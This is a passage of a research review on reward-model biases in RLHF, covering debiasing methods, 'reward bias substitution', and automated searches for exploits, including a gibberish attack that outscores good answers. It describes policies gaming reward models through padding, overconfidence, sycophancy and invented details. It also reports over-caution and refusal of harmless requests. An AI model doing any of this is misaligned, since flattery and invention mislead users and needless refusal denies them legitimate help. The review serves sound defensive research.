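Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, require the developer to name the bias and label every training pair for it, for example by recording which answer is longer. A small classifier learns to guess the label from the difference between the two answers' activations. The reward model then learns to predict people's choices while giving the classifier as little to work with as possible. The quantity it minimises is

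preference loss + λ × (estimated information about the bias in the activations).

The information term estimates mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also captures relationships that don't follow a straight line.

The method almost eliminated a planted bias towards formatting. Li and colleagues created the bias by adding a few pairs in which the response with bold type or a list was preferred for no good reason. These pairs made up only 0.7% and 1.4% of the training data, but they made a standard reward model favour bold type 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. With the extra term, both figures fell to about 51–52%, close to the ideal 50%.

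The preference for length was harder to remove. The correlation between length and score on a test set fell only from 0.53 to 0.47, although a policy trained against the new reward model wrote shorter answers than the baseline (679 tokens on average against 754). The standard reward model gave longer answers higher scores even though the preferred answers in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so balancing the data for length would not have caught this bias. Some of the preference may come from the underlying language model, and some may reflect real differences in quality.

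*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require the bias to be named. The network splits each activation into two parts. The final layer computes the score from the first part only, and a penalty limits how much information that part can carry. A second predictor learns to predict people's choices from the other part, while the network is trained to make those predictions fail. The two parts together must be enough to reconstruct the original activation, which stops the network from discarding information.

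Yang and colleagues tested their reward model by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. They then measured accuracy on pairs where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. A standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy compared with one trained on clean data, while theirs lost 1.7. Their model's scores on mathematics solutions also hardly varied with length, while the standard model gave longer solutions lower scores.

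They call the first part of the activation "causal", but nothing in the training procedure identifies what causes quality. Training keeps whatever predicts people's choices in the first part and removes it from the second. If flattery reliably predicts those choices, training would keep it in the first part too. The penalty on information may remove weak or redundant cues such as the inserted phrase, which would explain the good result, but that is no reason to expect it to remove a feature that annotators consistently reward.

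Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, offer a proof as well as a method. They assume that every text results from hidden factors, some of which depend on the named bias and some of which don't. If the bias has a rich enough effect on the first group, a model that fits the data perfectly can recover the second group, and a reward model trained on that group alone can't use the bias. In practice the fit is imperfect. On artificial data where the true factors were known, the recovered factors matched them with an R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

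| Method | Must the bias be named? | What the test measured | Standard reward model | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Accuracy when the worse answer opens with "Yes, you are right." | 82.6% | 88.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | No | Accuracy lost after training with a planted phrase | 11.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Ng and colleagues | Yes | Lowest accuracy as a planted phrase becomes less reliable | 47% | 63% |

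The three tests used different data, so their results can't be ranked against one another. All are described as tests of sycophancy, but each planted a fixed phrase. This is close to the easiest form of flattery to remove, because the words are always the same and have no bearing on whether the answer is right. The results are good evidence that training can remove a preference for a stock compliment, but much weaker evidence that it can remove a preference for answers that agree with a mistaken user without using a set phrase.

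Yang and colleagues' results also suggest caution about methods that don't name the bias they are meant to remove. They compared their method with InfoRM, an earlier one that compresses the activations to keep only what predicts people's choices. On pairs of mathematics solutions, the InfoRM reward model was nearly as accurate as a standard one, at 66.1% against 67.9%. But training against InfoRM reduced the share of problems the policy solved from 66.9% to 48.0%, even as the reward kept rising. Training the same starting policy against the standard reward model raised the share to 67.8%, and the new method raised it to 74.0%. The small difference between InfoRM and the standard model on the audit distribution therefore didn't reveal the much larger difference on the policy-induced distribution. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, so InfoRM might have done better with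 other settings.

### When the labellers share the error

Ng and colleagues also prove a result for biases that nobody has named, which helps to explain why flattery is harder to remove than length. The result relies on disagreement between labellers. Suppose one person judges answers by accuracy, relevance and length, and another by accuracy, relevance and confident tone. A reward model built only on the factors they share, accuracy and relevance, ignores both length and tone. The proof assumes that every labeller responds to all the genuine qualities and that no spurious factor influences every labeller.

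If both labellers also like answers that agree with the user, that agreement becomes a shared factor, and no analysis of their choices can distinguish it from real quality. The other condition fails when one labeller can't check facts, because accuracy is then no longer shared and the method would discard it along with the biases. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a named bias, so it's unclear how well the other version works in practice.

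Most labellers may share a preference for length as well, but a developer can count words and decide without their help that padding adds no value. The developer can also easily make a correct answer longer while keeping it correct, and so produce as many corrective pairs as needed. To correct a preference for agreeing with the user, someone has to know whether the user is right. A developer can build such pairs from questions with an answer key, but many questions people ask an assistant don't have one.

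Asking more people to judge each answer doesn't reliably help. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of answers in which one agreed with a misconception and the other explained why it was wrong. Five workers judged each pair, without internet access. They usually chose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These workers also had an advantage over real users, because the mistaken belief wasn't their own.

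Training can also make errors harder for people to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on a reading-comprehension test and by 18 points on programming problems. If a developer had used those judgements to correct the reward model, many of the new labels would have rewarded wrong answers.

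A reward model can still do better than its labellers' average choice. When Sharma and colleagues began each dialogue with the user asking for truthful answers and the assistant agreeing, the same Claude 2 reward model selected less sycophantic answers. It evidently contained information about truth that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect. Another of their tests shows how much room for improvement is left. They told a policy to agree with users, then picked the best of 4,096 answers. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a judge that always favoured the truth.

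In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it.

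## Does removing one bias push the model towards another?

It can. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a penalty on long answers. The answers got shorter, but the model also became more confident and got many more trivia questions wrong. They call this reward bias substitution, where a patch stops the model from exploiting one feature and the model exploits a related one more instead. If patches often do this, a developer could need many more patches than there are known biases. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't reliably detect the problem.

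### How pressure moves between features

Substitution requires correlated features, and spurious features are often correlated. Language models tend to hedge and elaborate when they are unsure, so their longer answers often contain more hedges. Fein and colleagues found that reward models underrate hedged answers. Rewarding length gives a policy some incentive to keep its hedges, because they add words. A length penalty removes that incentive, and dropping the hedges then raises the reward both by shortening the answer and by avoiding the reward model's bias against hedging.

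A penalty on length might also favour agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every post they used, other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. However, when the models gave a one-word verdict in a separate query, the verdict had no reliable relation to the length of the full answer.

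Many of these features also carry some real information. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy in mathematics and coding was highest at an intermediate answer length. Shortening answers can therefore help or hurt, depending on their original length.

The simplest patch for a single feature estimates its bonus and subtracts it:

corrected score = score − g × length.

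The number g comes from a regression that predicts the scores of some audit answers from features such as length, confidence and flattery. If 100 extra words add 0.4 points when the other features stay the same, the developer subtracts 0.4 points per 100 words. Rerunning the regression on the corrected scores gives a length coefficient of exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so checking the patch on the answers used to fit it will always show that it worked.

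The policy's answers differ from those the developer used, though, and g can depend heavily on which answers were used. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' simulations, the score included length plus length squared, with length measured in standard deviations from the average. Audit answers centred on the average length gave g = 1. Answers centred 1.5 standard deviations below it gave g = −1.4, so the correction would have rewarded the policy for writing more.

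*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports a similar problem in actual training. The reward came from a frozen network whose scores favoured short answers, and without a correction the policy's answers became 35% shorter. With a partial correction they became 4% shorter, with a stronger one 13% longer, and with the full correction 34% longer, a drift almost as large as the original but in the opposite direction.

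### What the length penalty did

In their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, as the policy. They scored its answers with Skywork-Llama 8B, one of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested, and trained the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to each prompt (here four) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They subtracted λ points from each answer's score for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting four times with different random seeds.

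They then asked the trained policies 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. They also gave them multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and counted how often the policies abandoned a right answer when a user objected.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
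| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Right answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The AUC is the probability that the policy states more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one. At λ = 8, the changes in the first four rows were statistically significant, while MMLU accuracy and sycophancy did not change measurably. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the patch worked.

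The experiment gives stronger evidence that the penalty did harm than that it did so by rewarding confidence. Stated confidence rose by 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the policy's new overconfidence comes from the drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the reward model rewarded the trained policy for confidence, or check whether the policy refused more questions. They used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The accuracy estimate at λ = 8 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52.

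The larger penalty (λ = 8) may also have been stronger than needed to correct the length bias. Without any penalty, training lengthened the answers by only 12 tokens, although a cap of 256 tokens may have hidden some of the preference for length. Setting λ to 4 was enough to undo the lengthening, and there the signs of overconfidence were at or near the limit of what four runs could detect. Setting it to 8 made the answers 22 tokens shorter than the original model's.

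The side effect can be excessive caution instead of confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied the same kind of penalty to three other language models. The win rate still fell late in training, and the policies had become over-cautious and refused too much. Miao and colleagues showed the over-caution through examples and did not measure it against an unpenalised policy.

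### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a patch's effects by comparing two policies, one trained against the original reward model and one against the patched version. They check whether the true reward changed and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one changed.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
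| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty of 8 falls in the bottom right cell. Contaminated success is the easiest outcome to mistake for real success, because the answers improve while another bias changes unnoticed. Overcorrection can mean that the patch was too strong or that the feature was useful. Trying weaker versions of the patch helps tell these apart. If some partial correction improves the true reward, the full one went too far, and if none does, the patch is removing real information.

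The definition of substitution covers any change in another spurious feature, even a decrease. A patch for length bias that also made a policy less overconfident would therefore count as contaminated, though a developer would probably welcome that result.

### Why a fixed test can't tell them apart

A small example shows how one patch can lead to four of these outcomes. Suppose a reward model's score is length + confidence + accuracy, with each feature measured in standard deviations, and people care only about accuracy. The three features are unrelated in the audit answers. The developer removes the bonus for length, which leaves confidence + accuracy.

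Suppose the developer trains four starting models against this reward model, and their answers differ only in how the features are correlated. If the features are normally distributed and the KL penalty has β = 1, training raises each feature's average by its covariance with the score. For a score like this one, that covariance is the sum of the feature's correlations with everything that earns points, including a correlation of 1 with itself.

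| Starting model | Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and accuracy | Patch's effect on confidence | Patch's effect on accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In model C, longer answers are less confident and more accurate. Under the original reward, confidence gains 1 from its own bonus but loses 0.5 because the policy also moves towards longer answers. The patch removes that loss, so confidence now rises by the full 1, even though its bonus hasn't changed. Accuracy now gains only 1 instead of 1.5, because it no longer gets the 0.5 that came from the move towards longer answers.

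The reward model, the patch and the audit answers are the same for all four models, so any score calculated from those answers is also the same, even if the developer knows each answer's true quality. Lamparth and colleagues' impossibility theorem uses a similar construction, except that their second feature decreases, whereas confidence increases in this example. The theorem covers ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed pairs and any combination of such measures, and adding more questions to the fixed test does not help.

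The proof requires audit answers that don't come from the starting model. If the answers do come from that model, a developer who knows β can estimate the effect of training by weighting each answer by e^(score/β). The estimate is unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes, which is also when a new exploit is hardest to foresee.

Tests that compare only rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. If a patch halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but the policy behaves as though the developer had doubled β, the weight on the KL penalty.

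The theorem proves that fixed tests can mislead but doesn't establish how often they do. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models and optimised a policy against each. Accuracy on a fixed test had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the policy's performance under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. So a fixed test is useful for comparing reward models but is a poor basis for certifying a particular patch.

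A second theorem gives a test that is sufficient to identify the outcome. The developer trains policies against the original and patched reward models, then compares the true reward and the average of every spurious feature in their answers. The theorem is close to true by definition, because these figures also define the outcomes, but developers can use it to decide what to measure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, under best-of-N or a short reinforcement-learning run, with at least two starting models from different families.

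The second theorem also assumes that the developer can measure true reward and knows which features are spurious. In practice the list of known spurious features is always incomplete, and Lamparth and colleagues write that even their better test certifies only "no substitution within the measured panel". A fall in true reward might still reveal a move to an unlisted feature, but only if the developer's measure of true reward detects it, and MMLU did not detect the harm from the length penalty.

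### Retesting published patches

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed the earlier length correction that Fein and colleagues compared with their own method of editing a reward model's activations. Because the correction uses the overall relation between length and score, it nearly removed the overall correlation between them, but not the correlation among answers to the same prompt.

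The two correlations can differ because length and score also vary from question to question. Suppose questions that call for long answers also tend to get high scores. Then 100 extra words might go with 1 extra point across all questions, but with only 0.3 points among answers to the same question. Best-of-N only compares answers to the same question, so subtracting 1 point per 100 words would leave a penalty of 0.7 points per 100 words. If hard questions get long answers and low scores, subtracting the overall trend removes too little, which may be why the same correction left a preference for longer answers on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

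Lamparth and colleagues report how each reward model performs when it picks the best of 64 answers to general instructions. The length-adjusted win rate is how often a judge prefers the patched model's choice to the unpatched model's, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Same-prompt correlation, unpatched | Same-prompt correlation, calibration | Same-prompt correlation, edit | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, edit |
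|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The calibration made all four newer models prefer shorter answers and significantly lowered the win rate of two of them. It also reduced the AllenAI model's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 67.9%. The edit did better, improving four of the five models. But it gave the AllenAI model the lowest win rate in the table, even though it removed nearly all of that model's length correlation. Calibration left the smallest Skywork model with the strongest bias against length, yet that model's choices improved slightly. Even the right kind of correlation therefore poorly predicts whether the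 answers improve.

Most of these differences are small. Lamparth and colleagues also measured no features besides length in this test, so the failures could be substitution or overcorrection.

They then surveyed 30 published works on removing reward-model biases and found none with enough evidence to certify success. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for the calibration and the edit, only the retests above showed this. Twelve others reported better answers from the trained policy but did not track enough other features to rule out one bias replacing another. The remaining 13, including those by Li and colleagues and Ng and colleagues, did not isolate the patch's effect on a policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's answers.

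Lamparth and colleagues judged the 30 patches by a standard they had introduced themselves, and many of the patches may still work well. But a developer can't tell from the published results which ones do.

### Correcting several features together

If the related biases are known, the obvious response is to remove them together. The following gains in accuracy show how much difference this can make for Model C. They are for policies that have all moved 1.5 nats from the starting point, which is how far the original reward model moves Model C at β = 1. The patched reward models need a lower β to move it that far because their scores vary less.

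| Bonuses removed | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.50 |
| Length | 1.22 |
| Length and confidence | 1.73 |

Removing both biases works best, but removing only one is worse than removing neither. A developer who tried the length patch alone might therefore give up on patching, even though removing the second bias as well would have helped. If the model only shifts among a few known features, a short list of corrections could still be enough, as long as developers make the corrections together and test the result on a trained policy.

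There is some evidence that several biases can be corrected together. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a correction for biases including length and exclamation marks. It improved the reward model's accuracy on pairs where these biases favour the worse answer, without reducing accuracy overall. Earlier length corrections had often made similar gains but reduced accuracy on pairs where the better answer was longer. However, these results come from fixed pairs, so they can't rule out that a policy would shift to exploiting another bias during training. Yang and colleagues' method made scores less sensitive to both length and a planted phrase, and also raised the share of mathematics problems that the policy solved. That is stronger evidence, but true reward can increase even if the policy is also exploiting another bias.

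Some biases may have a common source. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding by Beigi and colleagues (2026) that exploits based on length and on sycophancy look nearly identical in a reward model's internal activations. A policy trained to use one also used the other more. A patch that targets what they share might remove both.

None of this helps with a feature that nobody has listed. If the reward model in the example also gave points for invented quotations, a policy could still collect those points after the bonuses for length and confidence were removed. This would be another case of the nearest unblocked strategy, here with a learned score. A joint patch over ten features would still miss any unlisted one, though the remaining exploits may be rarer or less harmful than after a patch over two.

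The substitute biases reported so far are familiar ones. Besides overconfidence and excessive caution, Lamparth and colleagues' survey includes a case from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which reweighted a reward model's training data to reduce its biases. Accuracy on one group of easy safety questions fell by 44 percentage points, apparently because the reward model had shifted towards short refusals of harmless requests. A fixed test revealed the shift because it happened to include such requests. These results fit the idea that removing one bias pushes a model towards another from a short list, but researchers can report only the features they measure, so these studies would not have detected a policy's shift towards an unfamiliar one.

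## What do searches for unknown exploits find?

Searches for unknown exploits mostly find variants of padding, confident tone and flattery. But searches that don't start from a list of suspected exploits have also found preferences that nobody had thought to test for, such as one for triple spaces between words, and an attack that didn't require readable text found gibberish that scores higher than good answers. Some of these exploits are already common in ordinary answers, so training could reinforce them from the first step. Others are so improbable that a policy would almost certainly never write them.

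### Evolving a list of biases

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, looked inside a 7-billion-parameter reward model for the features that most affect its score. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had less success with that approach and built a search that requires only the model's scores. They applied it to Skywork-Llama 8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time and is the reward model from Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty experiment.

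They count a feature as a bias if adding it to an answer raises the reward model's score on average, while a judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) usually prefers the answer without it. They wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, generated prompts for each, and ran the search on one topic at a time:

1. Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores their answers.
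2. A language model compares high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same prompt and proposes features that might explain the difference. Merging similar proposals leaves 64 candidates.
3. Another model rewrites answers to add each candidate feature, changing as little else as possible. The reward model and the judge compare the answers before and after.
4. The search keeps the 16 candidates that best combine a higher score with a low opinion from the judge, and a language model writes four variations of each. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the search has tried 320 candidates.
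5. The ten best face a stricter test on new prompts, with three different models doing the rewriting.

Wang and colleagues then removed duplicates and features that people wouldn't mind. This left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The table averages the results over the three rewriting models, and its last column gives the share of the original answers that already had the feature.

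| Topic | Feature added | Change in score | Judge prefers it | Already present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quotation from a named official, without a source | +1.21 | 13% | 1.6% |
| The model's consciousness | Explanations of terms in brackets | +1.72 | 34% | 5.5% |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | +0.79 | 12% | 10.2% |
| Politics | Opening claim to be objective | +1.27 | 39% | 0.4% |
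| Politics | Triple spaces between words | +1.16 | 2% | 0.0% |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | +0.56 | 22% | 33.1% |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.82 | 21% | 6.0% |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | +1.21 | 33% | 16.5% |
| Unethical behaviour | Checklist for reporting the behaviour | +1.47 | 20% | 0.0% |
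| Unethical behaviour | Common mistakes that get people caught | +1.19 | 34% | 5.5% |

Several of these are familiar. Praise for vigilance is a form of flattery, and the bracketed explanations are padding. The rest look more varied, but some may have a common cause. In about half of the before-and-after examples that Wang and colleagues print, the original answer is a refusal of one or two sentences, such as "I can't help with that." The rewritten version adds a line about mental health, or about how people get caught. A reward model that penalized short refusals would give a higher score to almost any addition, and one patch might then fix several of the exploits in the table. Wang and colleagues told the rewriting models to keep the length about the same, but they accept that they can't fully separate a feature from other changes that come with it.

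Wang and colleagues also showed that one of the biases they found was a special case of a broader one. On prompts about made-up events, the reward model gave higher scores to answers that quoted an official about the event. They suspected that other inventions would raise the score too, so they wrote a more general feature by hand, the presence of specific, plausible and false details about the event. Adding such details raised the score by 2.5 points, about twice as much as the quotation did, and the judge preferred the invented version only 16% of the time. This bias is close to the known one towards a confident tone, since only the honest answer includes an admission of not knowing. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may help to explain why RLHF makes answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

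### Preferences that depend on the question

The search reached triple spaces indirectly. One of the sampled answers about politics contained a typo, so the language model proposed "minor spelling or typographical errors" as a candidate. Repeated words came next, as a variation on that. Both lowered the reward model's score, but the search kept them, presumably because the judge almost never preferred them. The next variation, extra spacing, raised the score by 0.9 points, and triple spaces followed.

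Wang and colleagues tried triple spaces on all 20 topics and found that they raised scores by 2.4 points on conspiracy theories but lowered them by 3.7 on workplace emails. The average effect across the topics was less than 0.1 points, so a developer who tested a mixture of prompts would probably have concluded that spacing doesn't affect the reward model's scores.

The reward model's preference for lists was also limited to some prompts. Adding a list changed the average score by only 0.02 points on 512 varied prompts, but raised it by 2.3 points on 64 requests for how-to guides. Some of that increase is deserved, because instructions are easier to follow as numbered steps.

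Such preferences multiply the work of testing, since 100 features and 20 topics give 2,000 combinations to check. But they don't necessarily require as many patches. Hardly anyone wants triple spaces in any answer, so a developer can strip them out everywhere with one line of code. Patching the preference for lists is harder because the patch has to preserve the bonus where a list helps.

### From explanations to patches

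*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used what it found to retrain the reward models. It first trained a language model to compare two answers and name the features that made a reward model score one higher. To check an explanation, another model adds the named feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. The explainer was trained to prefer explanations that pass, but even then only 38–48% of its explanations passed.

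To find biases, they ran the explainer on 50 pairs of answers for each of three reward models. They kept the explanations that passed where the reward model disagreed with the human choice, and merged similar ones. For RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model, this left six:

- padding;
- formal or technical wording;
- repeating the user's own details back to them;
- adding related topics that the user didn't ask about;
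- wording that is more definite than the evidence supports;
- precise statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence".

Five of the six are ways to make an answer look fuller, more expert or more certain. The sixth is less familiar. It is also awkward to patch, because developers want to reward well-founded estimates of uncertainty. It differs from the vague hedges that Fein and colleagues found reward models underrate. Most of the list is familiar, which isn't surprising because a sample of 50 pairs can only reveal biases that are common in ordinary answers.

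He and colleagues then rewrote rejected answers to contain these features, to teach the reward model that the features don't make a worse answer better. This gave between 528 and 811 new pairs for each reward model, which they mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs. For comparison, they trained another copy of each reward model on the same total number of ordinary pairs. The table gives scores on RewardHackBench, a test of whether reward models resist such tricks.

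| Reward model | Before retraining | Ordinary pairs only | Half targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen 1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary pairs alone produced more than half of the improvement for each of the three models. The targeted pairs added a further 3.1, 2.5 and 0.4 points. On a second test, JudgeBiasBench, they added 5.3, 4.4 and 0.3 points. General accuracy rose or fell by less than two points. The Skywork model, which was the best at the start, gained little on either test, and its score on sycophantic answers fell from 79.5 to 77.1.

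The search therefore found features worth patching in two of the three models. But He and colleagues didn't train a policy against any of the patched models, so their results can't rule out the kind of substitution Lamparth and colleagues found.

### Leftovers from the training data

Some of a reward model's biases come from how people collected its comparisons. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 copies of a small reward model on different subsets of the same data, so that each comparison was in the training data for 20 copies but not for the other five. If the copies trained on a comparison give the preferred answer a 90% chance of winning on average, and the others give it 40%, the difference of 50 points measures how far the model has memorised that comparison. They then looked for features that predict this difference, using 84 properties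 of each answer and information about the annotators and the models that wrote the answers.

On PRISM, whose answers came from 21 language models, the strongest predictor was which model had written the answer. The reward models had learned to recognise the styles of the models people usually preferred. They scored those styles higher on new comparisons too, and memorised the cases where people had chosen differently. Style is a reasonable clue to quality in that dataset, but a policy could copy the style without the quality. Fein and colleagues found a similar bias towards particular models' writing styles.

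On Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen comparisons from annotators with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these annotators didn't differ from the others in their English or choice of topics. But almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and the reward models seem to have memorised traces of that wave. A policy has no control over who asks it a question, so this artefact makes the scores less reliable but doesn't offer an obvious exploit.

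On new comparisons, the reward models also relied too heavily on two familiar features, length and whether the answer complied with the request. But all the features together explained only 52% of the variation in performance on unseen comparisons for PRISM, and 38% for Community Alignment. Some of the remaining variation must be noise in people's choices, and some could be due to features missing from the list.

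### Trying every word

Only an exhaustive search can guarantee that nothing was missed. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk et al., 2025) reports such a search for single-token answers. Each of ten open reward models scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, and to variations on that question. The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

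One of a Gemma model's highest-scoring words for the greatest thing ever was "sonder", coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. It also scored well as the *worst* thing ever, as did "depends" and "impossible", so some words score highly for opposite questions. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After adjusting for how positive or negative the words were, this held for five of the ten reward models on the "greatest" prompt and for eight on the "worst" prompt.

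At the other end of the rankings, words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", appeared among slurs and fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues think this happened because such words are common in the unsafe answers that annotators reject. Scores that are too low reward a policy for not mentioning these groups, although they aren't exploits.

The guarantee holds only for very short answers. The Llama vocabulary allows 16 billion two-token answers, which would take about six months to score at 1,000 per second. Three-token answers would take more than 60,000 years. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. It found similar patterns but can miss high-scoring answers.

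In later work, Christian and colleagues tested how much preference data it takes to remove the values that reward models inherit from their base models. They trained pairs of reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. The difference in how the two ranked words about individual success and words about relationships shrank as the data grew, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from both at that point. Another developer's pair still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that developer's method deliberately preserves more of the base model.

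That is a lot of comparisons to fix a bias, and Christian and colleagues tracked only two kinds of value in this experiment. But the comparisons weren't chosen to correct the bias, so a targeted set might work with far fewer.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

All of these exploits can be described in words, partly because most of the searches looked for descriptions. Bukharin and colleagues also restricted their attacks on reward models to readable text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*.

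A language model writes sensible text, so reinforcement learning would normally never come across high-scoring gibberish. Zhang and colleagues got round this with a fixed substitution table:

1. An attacking language model writes an ordinary answer to a prompt.
2. The table replaces each token with a different one, which turns the answer into nonsense.
3. The reward model scores the nonsense.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the attacker more likely to write whatever turned into high-scoring nonsense. There is no KL penalty.

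In one version, the table was a random shuffle of the vocabulary. In the other, the attacker and the reward model came from different model families, which assign different words to the same token number. Zhang and colleagues then used 100 new prompts to compare 800 attack answers with answers from GPT-5, an OpenAI model. The percentages are the share of comparisons in which the gibberish scored higher.

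| Reward model | GPT-5's answers | Random tokens | Attack, mismatched vocabularies | Attack, shuffled vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 17.5 | −3.4 (0%) | 33.6 (97.6%) | 43.8 (100%) |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 8.1 | −7.9 (1%) | 16.9 (97.9%) | 14.8 (92.9%) |

Random tokens scored low, which shows that the reward models don't score all nonsense highly. The attack found particular patterns, such as long repetitions of programming terms like "BrowserAnimationModule" mixed with scraps of several languages. With the shuffled vocabulary, the attack on Skywork-Llama had a success rate of only 1.1% before training.

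It is unclear why these patterns score so well. When Zhang and colleagues cut the answers from the mismatched-vocabulary attack on Skywork-Llama to 1,792 tokens, the average score was about 7, compared with above 30 at the full 2,048 tokens. Either the total length or something in the last 256 tokens may matter, but this test can't distinguish between them.

The researchers trained a new attacker for each reward model and didn't test whether gibberish that fools one also fools the other. They also didn't retrain the reward models on the gibberish, which they suggest as future work. The experiment therefore shows that strange exploits exist in two leading reward models, but not how many patches they would take. Gibberish scoring too high is itself a describable failure mode, and a developer might not need to understand the patterns to address it, since a filter that rejects text no language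 model would plausibly write could block most of it.

### Which exploits would training reach?

The finds fall into four overlapping groups.

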